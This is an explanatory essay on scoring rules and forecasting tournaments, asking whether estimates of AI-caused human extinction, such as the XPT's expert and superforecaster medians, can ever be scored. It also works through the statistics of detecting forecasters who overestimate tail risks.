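# Can forecasting tournaments score estimates of AI catastrophe?

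## What forecasting tournaments score and what AI-catastrophe estimates claim

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for stated events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015, when the US intelligence community paid university teams to predict oil prices, naval clashes, changes of leader and hundreds of other events. A small group of volunteers, the "superforecasters", became known for beating the other participants year after year. Researchers have since asked forecasters with similar records how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity this century. Their answers differ greatly from those of AI specialists. The two groups' scores cannot be compared for decades, and nobody would be left to compare them if humanity were wiped out. The event is also, on most estimates, a tail risk,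 meaning a very unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

### From question to score

Forecasting tournaments began as a remedy for vague predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, and that a pundit whose prediction looks wrong can always say that the event almost happened or will happen yet. A tournament question has to be precise enough to rule out both problems. One question from the first year asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or a confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The listed ways of leaving office and the date are the question's resolution criteria, and resolving the question means using those criteria to establish what happened.

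Participants entered a chance between 0% and 100% and could change it as often as they liked until the question closed. As Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the organisers averaged each person's score over days as well as questions, which rewarded being right early. Participants were paid a flat $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, but good forecasters got a place on a leader board.

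The official measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25 whatever happens. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a forecaster who put a 40% chance on Bashar al-Assad losing the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Assad stayed in office, so the forecast scored 0.16. It would have scored 0.36 if he had lost the presidency.

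The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(*f*) if the event happens, ln(1 − *f*) if it does not

Log scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The log rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule does. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1 but a log score of minus infinity.

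### Why honesty is the best policy under both rules

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and reports 70%. If it rains, the Brier score is 0.09 and the log score is −0.36; if it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and −1.20. The table shows whether the forecaster could do better by reporting something else, giving the scores they should expect for several possible reports, given their 70% belief.

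| Reported chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if dry | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The Brier score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Hedging towards 50% or exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, the expected Brier score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The expected log score, *p* ln(*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), is highest when *f* equals *p*.

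A small change to the scoring rule can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. If the organisers scored the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Anyone whose belief was even slightly above or below 50% would do best to report 100% or 0%, respectively.

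A proper scoring rule only removes a reason for forecasters to misreport their beliefs. An honest forecaster can still be badly informed, and only outcomes can reveal this. Neither formula gives a score until the outcome is known.

### How the superforecasters earned their name

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, turned to tournaments after finding that political experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. His study, published in 2005, covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who took part anonymously and did not compete with one another. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting competition among five university-based groups. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best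 method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

After the first year, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, sixty people, into five elite teams of "superforecasters". If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. Mellers and colleagues report scores on a scale twice as wide as the one above, so their figures are halved here. On forecasts made in a question's first week, the superforecasters averaged about 0.13. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question. In a question's last week, the figures were about 0.04 and 0.13. Luck alone is a poor explanation for this advantage, but some of it may have come from working with other strong forecasters,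 or even from being called superforecasters, and Tetlock's group planned experiments to find out how much.

The forecasters also did well on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions and found that confidence roughly matched accuracy, with overconfidence of about 3%, or 1% among people who had both training and a team. Calibration is only part of the skill, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes wet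 days from dry ones.

These questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. Forecasters got results soon enough to learn from them, and there were enough results to separate skill from chance. The results are strong evidence that superforecasters are good at forecasting short-run geopolitics, and this is the record they bring to other subjects.

### Two numbers for the end of humanity

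In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on the risks concerned estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes it in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by a given year. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote median estimates for 2100 of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

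That is one chance in 33 against one in about 260. Months of argument, with money on offer for persuading others, did little to close the gap. Anyone who doubted a forecast about Berlusconi could check it in January, but the organisers knew that this case was different. Tetlock was among the first to say that his own method did not carry over unchanged. Shortly before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people could act on, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly and good short-run stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find.

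### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor quote the two medians in order to reject them. They accept that people may forecast AI extinction as an academic exercise or for private decisions, but they object to governments relying on the results. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI extinction.

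A forecaster might estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers price a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They admit that AI extinction differs from other events only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Tetlock's side has emphasized this point, arguing that although a country leaving the euro had no precedent in 2015, one could still treat it as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. But tournament researchers also concede part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023),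 in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, write that nuclear war, bioterrorism and pandemics are hard to model because there are few observations and they are hard to classify.

Without past cases, a forecaster might reason from theory, as astronomers can about asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory links progress in AI to human extinction.

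The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine an accurate election forecaster who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to expect skill at predicting aliens. They add that habitually overestimating very rare events barely changes a forecaster's ordinary scores, and they support this by calculating how many forecasts it would take to detect the habit.

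A single figure can also hide how a forecaster's uncertainty is spread. As Narayanan and Kapoor observe in a footnote, a proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting the average of their uncertainty. Someone who is 60% sure that the risk is one in a million and 40% sure that it is 10% expects to score best by reporting about 4%, despite thinking that the risk is probably negligible.

Their political argument would hold even if some of this were wrong. They argue that a state must give people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a number without a method behind it is not a reason. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who cite high estimates to justify restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models.

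### The case for writing them down

Defenders of such forecasts answer that the alternative is to describe risks in words, which has worked worse. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean better odds, as Mellers and colleagues recount. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. But numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who offered a 15% chance of AI doom as a sign of optimism.

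A second benefit is that people can follow a number over time. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion came on 24 February. Newspaper readers in those weeks had to interpret articles that called an invasion unlikely and a president who called it a "distinct possibility". If the aim is to follow changes in a forecast, it is no defect that a repeat of the XPT might give different figures, although Narayanan and Kapoor count this against it. The invasion confirmed within weeks that the Ukraine forecast had moved in the right direction, whereas a rising estimate of AI extinction would show that opinion had moved but not whether it had moved towards the truth.

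The defence is strongest on disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10%, and both agree that they would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack blacked out the US power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives that attack a 1% chance, their extinction estimate can consistently rise at most a hundredfold when it happens, to one in ten thousand, because today's estimate is already a weighted average over futures with and without the attack. The colleague gives the attack an 80% chance, so the 10% estimate already includes most of its effect and can rise to at most 12.5%. After the attack, their estimates would therefore still be more than a thousandfold apart. They could not have worked this out if they had only called the risk "remote" and "serious".

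Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice is also open to question, because their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk compares two probabilities without stating either. They would presumably reply with their argument about the burden of proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call AI a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI has its effects, and they want society's resilience to become central to managing its risks.

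### Scorable, accurate, useful

Much of this exchange runs together whether anyone can score the forecasts, whether they are accurate, and whether they are of any use.

Scoring requires an outcome that people are still around to record, and enough outcomes to tell skill from luck. An estimate can be accurate without being scored. The superforecasters' 0.38% may be an excellent reading of the evidence, and so may the experts' 3%, but without a score we lack the usual way to find out which one is. The obvious substitute is to compare forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions, but so far this hasn't helped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that short-run accuracy in the XPT showed no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

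The usefulness of an estimate depends on the decision it informs. With about eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths and a 0.38% chance to 30 million. A government willing to act against any risk above one in a thousand would act on either figure, so the disagreement between experts and superforecasters would hardly matter to it. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and the same government might reasonably turn to other dangers. It would therefore need to know whether both groups' estimates could be thousands of times too high, and Narayanan and Kapoor contend that no track record can show this.

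## How scoring rules treat a single low-probability forecast

The XPT's median forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were 3% from the experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters will score slightly better. The table gives the scores for both outcomes.

| | 3% forecast | 0.38% forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no extinction | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
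| Brier score, extinction | 0.941 | 0.992 | 0.05 |
| Log score, no extinction | −0.030 | −0.004 | 0.027 |
| Log score, extinction | −3.51 | −5.57 | 2.07 |

A Brier margin of 0.0009 is tiny. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance instead of 50% gains 0.09 if that candidate wins, which is a hundred times as much.

The gap in log scores has a more useful meaning because it converts into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an outcome was under one forecast than under another. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so survival gives a ratio of 1.027 in the superforecasters' favour. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the 0.027 in the table. An observer who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would, after survival, put 50.7% on the superforecasters' forecast and 49.3% on the experts'.

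The XPT also asked whether, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. A century without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the lower number, favouring the superforecasters by a ratio of 1.11 and moving the same observer from 50% to 52.7% on their side. Only the catastrophe itself would give strong evidence, with a ratio of 5.6 in favour of the experts, enough to move the observer from 50% to 85% on their side.

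### What a wrong number costs

Forecasters can't know the outcome in advance, so the expected score is what matters when they choose a number. Suppose one forecaster says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, and another says one in a million when the true chance is 1%. Under the Brier rule, each can expect to score about 0.0001 worse than if they had reported the true chance, because the expected penalty for an error is the squared distance between the reported and true chances. Under the log rule, the overestimate worsens the expected score by 0.010 and the underestimate by 0.082, about eight times as much.

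The two forecasters also differ in how often they lose points. The overestimator loses 0.010 almost every time. The underestimator scores about 0.010 better than an honest forecaster 99 times in 100 and loses 9.2 the other time. The underestimator therefore looks like the better forecaster until the large loss occurs.

Karger and colleagues want tournaments on existential risk to use log scoring because it is more sensitive than the Brier rule to differences between small probabilities, and because they think it suits the mistakes that matter most in this field. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score, but can recover by doing well on other questions. Under log scoring, the same forecast scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

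Some scholars would go further and deliberately penalize underestimates more than overestimates, on the grounds that missing a real threat to humanity is far worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the organisers multiplied the penalty by ten whenever the event happened. A forecaster who believed the chance was *p* would then get the best expected score by reporting

10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*)

which turns an honest 1% into 9.2%. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out the general result: if organisers multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the rule stops being proper, and forecasters do best by applying the same weight to their beliefs. The log rule's eightfold difference is not of this kind. It makes some mistakes more expensive than others, but it leaves the honest report as the best one.

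In principle, a minister who knew about the factor of ten could convert 9.2% back to 1%, but only if every forecaster had adjusted by exactly the right amount. Karger and colleagues expect that skewed rules would mostly confuse and exasperate people. They would rather have forecasters supply unbiased numbers and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm. If ministers ignore any risk below 1%, the remedy is to educate them. Karger and colleagues also predict that skewed rules will appeal most to people who think the danger is imminent and regard worries about long-run credibility as foolish. Including safety margins in forecasts also creates a practical problem, because a reader who suspects that a number already contains one can't tell how much more to add.

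Organisers can also skew a scoring rule by accident. In the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, they averaged each person's score over the days a question stayed open. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this kind of averaging can reward dishonesty, because a question that ends early counts as much as one that runs its full term. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year. If the event happens, the early forecast determines the whole score; if it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two of the 52 weeks. A forecaster therefore maximises their expected score by reporting 74% at the start, or 21% if the event's true chance is 1%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis,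 would have had this structure.

This flaw can be fixed by weighting each score by the share of the planned period that the question ran. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during the original competition and that other participants had voted against fixing it. Its own platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

### Does uncertainty justify the high end?

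The log rule can penalize underestimates much more than overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster with only a range in mind should therefore rationally report the higher end of it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The table shows how much worse each report would score than the best possible report.

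| Report | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.262 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.017 |

Both rules favour the mean, about 5%. The asymmetry appears in the last column, where the low end is penalised about fifteen times as heavily as the high end, so a forecaster who had to choose one end would do better to choose 10%. But nobody has to choose an end, as Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote on averages implies.

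Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might better capture what we mean by a true belief, but the mean is the right number for predicting how often something happens. If there were 20,000 questions like this one, half with a true chance of 0.01% and half with a true chance of 10%, about 1,001 of the events would happen, which is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this result is close to the top of the range, at 500 times the low figure and half the high one. But this comes from averaging, and would be the same under the Brier rule, which has no asymmetry. The weak point is the 50% weight on the 10% scenario, because the 5% forecast is unjustified if the forecaster has no good reason for that weight.

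### When nobody is left to pay

All of this assumes that forecasters receive their scores whatever happens, which they can't if humanity goes extinct. If a score only counts when people survive, any probability of extinction above zero makes it worse. The best report is therefore zero, even for a forecaster who believes the chance is 30%. The log rule's infinite penalty for a mistaken zero doesn't change this, because nobody would be left to impose it.

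Forecasters still have an incentive to understate the probability of catastrophes short of extinction, but it is weaker. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 12% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, and thinks that such a disaster would halve the chance of a payout. Reporting 6.4% would then maximize the forecaster's expected payout.

Delay can instead encourage forecasts that are too high. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who wrote that a "yes" on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies would bring a lot of points, while a "no" could come only in about five years, when they probably wouldn't care. A question about extinction by 2100 offers someone forecasting in 2022 little reward for either outcome.

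One way round the problem is for the sceptic to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. Each man can therefore benefit from being right, because Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before the world ends and Caplan doubles his money if it doesn't.

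The table shows the highest chance of doom at which a sceptic would still break even on these terms. Caplan risks $100 to gain $100, so the break-even chance would be 50% if only the stakes mattered. It is lower because the $100 could earn interest for 13 years and Yudkowsky might not pay.

| Real interest available elsewhere | Repayment certain if the world survives | 20% chance of default |
|---|---|---|
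| 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | loses even if doom is impossible |
| 5.5% | about 0% | loses even if doom is impossible |

Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In the comments on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader thought the main uncertainty was whether both sides would remember to settle. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive.

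iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the equivalence explicit: a bet of this type is a loan with all the interest deferred to the end. It also identifies an awkward feature of the design. A pessimist who sincerely expects the world to end has every reason to spend the money, which makes repayment less likely if the world survives. The more sincere the pessimist, the worse the credit risk.

Such bets are also far too imprecise to measure the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. If the two groups' figures applied to the 13 years of the bet, and money earned 2% a year elsewhere, a fair repayment on $100 would be about $133 for someone who put the risk at 3% and $130 for someone who put it at 0.38%. The implied interest rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points a year, and any doubt about repayment would outweigh that difference.

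In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports making the same kind of deal with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, by January 2030. Doubling money in under four years takes a real return of more than 18.9% a year, so a borrower would have to be much more pessimistic to accept these terms than to accept Yudkowsky's. The terms give only a rough lower limit on that pessimism, and only if the borrower could get cheaper credit elsewhere and cares only about the money.

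### Prizes for coming first

Most tournaments give prizes or titles to whoever ranks highest, rather than paying people according to their scores. Superforecasters, for example, earned their name by finishing in the top 2%. Ranking changes what forecasters should report if they want to win. Suppose two people believe that an event has a 3% chance, and only the better score wins a prize. If one reports 3% and the other reports zero, then by their own estimate the one who reports zero has a 97% chance of winning.

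With more rivals, overstating the probability can become the better strategy. If a hundred competitors have already reported zero and ties are settled by drawing lots, a newcomer who also reports zero has slightly less than a 1% chance of winning. Reporting 100% gives the newcomer a 3% chance, because they win alone if the event happens. Such a contest can therefore produce forecasts that are far too low or far too high, depending on what people expect their rivals to report.

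*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites the winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results. He or she modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions each. Skilled forecasters who took the question closest to 50% and moved their answer at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly. The advantage of this strategy shrinks as the number of questions grows.

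Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Because there are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, some changes to a forecast don't affect who wins. They make honesty the best strategy by using a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize, but on a single improbable event this hardly rewards accuracy. In a two-person lottery based on the Brier score, if humanity survived, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% would have a 50.04% chance of winning, and one who put it at 3% would have a 49.96% chance.

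### Judging forecasters after a disaster

Outside tournaments, people mostly judge forecasters after something has gone wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people; the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can succeed by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

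Lerch and colleagues simulate a perfect forecaster, who makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist", who adds a large constant to each of the perfect forecaster's forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. When only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes are counted, the perfect forecaster's error is 2.12 and the extremist's is 1.61, so the ranking reverses. Scoring whole probability distributions instead of single best guesses doesn't prevent this if the evaluation still covers only the extreme cases.

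The forecaster's dilemma arises when forecasts are scored only after a disaster, which makes 100% the best report. Extinction creates the opposite problem, because forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so the best report is zero. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe that left most people alive could suffer from the forecaster's dilemma, since survivors would look for whoever had given the strongest warning.

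Statisticians have found a way to emphasize extreme outcomes without rewarding alarmism. If forecasters give a full probability distribution for the number of people AI will kill by 2100, an organiser can turn it into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the toll will exceed a million, a hundred million or a billion, and add up the Brier scores with more weight on the higher thresholds. Because the weights depend on the threshold and not on the outcome, a false alarm still worsens the forecaster's score. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a score of this type again ranked the perfect forecaster ahead of the extremist, with scores of 0.018 and 0.575 respectively (lower is better).

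A single yes-or-no question has only one threshold, so the weighting multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change how forecasters compare. Weighted scores also don't usually make it easier to detect the better forecaster. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, a theorem by Neyman and Pearson shows that the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio, which the ordinary log score already provides. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends weighted scores for a narrower purpose. They can be used to identify a forecaster who is good on extremes and poor on everything else.

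No proper scoring rule can reliably assess some features of extreme risk. Suppose AI could never kill more than a billion people, and one forecaster gets the whole distribution of possible death tolls right. Another copies that forecast but moves one millionth of the probability to the death of everyone. The copy's expected log score is worse by only about one millionth, and moving less probability can make the gap arbitrarily small. Yet the worst case is at most a billion deaths in the first forecast and everyone's death in the second. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that the same problem arises under every proper scoring rule, both for the worst possible outcome and for measures of how quickly probability falls as outcomes get larger. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and finds no benefit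 in using proper scores to assess these features.

The theorem does not cover the probability of a single stated event. Both the Brier rule and the log rule give a forecaster who believes 0.38% a reason to say 0.38%, provided the forecaster receives the score. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that less extreme features, such as the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, are easier to score. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take a very large number of cases even when a suitable score exists.

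## How many resolved questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take to detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with all probabilities between 0 and 1 equally common. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is impossible to detect empirically.

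A hundred million questions is more than any tournament will ever include, but the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, whereas tournament forecasters all answer the same questions.

### Where the hundred million comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasoning in a footnote. Let *e* be G's floor, here 0.01. F and G disagree only about events whose true chance is below *e*, which make up a fraction *e* of all events. On those events, F's expected score is better by an amount of order *e* under the log rule and *e*² under the Brier rule. Averaging over all events multiplies both by *e*, so F's advantage per question is of order *e*² under the log rule, or about 0.0001 points, and *e*³ under the Brier rule, or about 0.000001 points.

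Luck can easily hide such a small advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1 under both rules, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage can be detected only when the standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage, which requires *N* to be of order 1/*e*⁴ (a hundred million) for the log score and 1/*e*⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

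The footnote leaves out constant factors. Including them raises the log figure to about 2 billion and the Brier figure to about 2 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor have not exaggerated how hard the comparison they describe is.

Most of the difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. Even someone who knows every true probability expects a log score of −0.69 on a coin toss and −0.06 on an event with a 1% chance. If F draws more coin tosses than G, F will look worse for reasons unrelated to skill. Luck in the outcomes adds more noise, because F and G are surprised by different events. MacKay (2025) concludes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. The thought experiment is therefore a good warning against comparing one pundit's record on elections with another's record on wars.

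### Giving F and G the same questions

A forecaster's expected Brier score includes a term, *p*(1 − *p*), that depends only on the true probability *p*. As Aldous points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021), this term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels when one contestant's score is subtracted from another's. F and G also give the same forecast on 99% of the questions, so they get the same score on those. The difference between their total scores and the noise in that difference both come only from the 1% of questions in the tail.

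Take an event whose true chance *p* is below *e*. F gains about *e* − *p* on G in log score if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(*e*/*p*) if it does, so the expected gain is about *e* − *p* − *p* ln(*e*/*p*). Integrating this over *p* from 0 to *e* gives *e*²/2 − *e*²/4, so F's average lead is *e*²/4 per question. The noise comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen. Integrating *p* ln²(*e*/*p*) over the same range gives a mean squared lead that is also *e*²/4.

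Under the Brier rule, F gains *e*² − *p*² if the event doesn't happen and loses about 2(*e* − *p*) if it does. If *p* is the true probability, F's expected gain is (*e* − *p*)². Integrated over *p* from 0 to *e*, the expected gain is *e*³/3 and the expected squared gain is about *e*⁴/3.

F has a 95% chance of being ahead once F's expected total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions needed is 1.645² times the mean squared lead per question, divided by the square of the mean lead per question. The table shows the results for a floor of 1%.

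| | F's mean lead per question | Mean squared lead | Questions needed, same for both | Questions needed, different for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | *e*²/4 | *e*²/4 | 108,000 | 2 billion |
| Brier score | *e*³/3 | *e*⁴/3 | 81,000 | 2 trillion |

Either way, roughly 100,000 questions are enough. The Brier rule loses its large disadvantage because it shrinks the noise along with the lead. Only about 1,000 of those questions lie in the tail, so organisers who wanted to test forecasters for G's habit could leave out the rest, on which F and G agree.

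These figures rest on a normal approximation. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) warns that this approximation is unreliable for probabilities close to zero. Among 1,080 tail questions, only about five events would happen, and the result depends heavily on which five. An exact calculation for the log score gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 108,000 questions, instead of 95%, and raises the number needed for 95% to about 140,000. This correction is small compared with the difference between needing thousands of questions and needing billions.

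The thought experiment is also a poor model of the mistake that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, which is overestimating tail risks by orders of magnitude. Most of G's overestimates are much smaller. Half of the tail events have a true chance above 0.5%, so for those G's 1% is less than double the truth. Only one tail event in 10,000 has a true chance below one in a million. Most of the 1,000 tail questions serve to detect small exaggerations, and large ones are much easier to detect.

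Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about existing track records. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments behind the superforecasters' reputation deliberately used questions whose answers the question writers thought 10% to 90% likely. The tournaments asked more than 400 of these questions over four years. If the question writers judged the chances correctly, F and G would have given identical forecasts on every one, so a superforecaster could have had G's habit without scoring any worse. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their training and selection methods to help less as events get rarer, until the benefit approaches zero. They add that nobody knows how rare events must be for this to happen, because nobody had tested the methods on tail risks.

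### Close contests take thousands of questions

Forecasters who nearly agree are hard to tell apart, even when they answer the same questions. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs a prediction contest for each football World Cup. MacKay won the 2010 contest, which covered 64 matches, with an average Brier score 0.002 better than that of a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck. By MacKay's rule of thumb, if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

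Simulations give similar results. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus, compares a perfect forecaster with versions of the same forecaster that have random errors added. With 100 shared questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. The worst of the error-prone forecasters beat the perfect one in about 8% of 50-question tournaments.

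Some fields have enough outcomes to tell apart forecasters of similar skill. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019. The betting odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calculates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect the small advantages over market prices that it simulated.

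In the XPT, the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. A disagreement of that size takes far fewer questions to settle than one between nearly tied forecasters.

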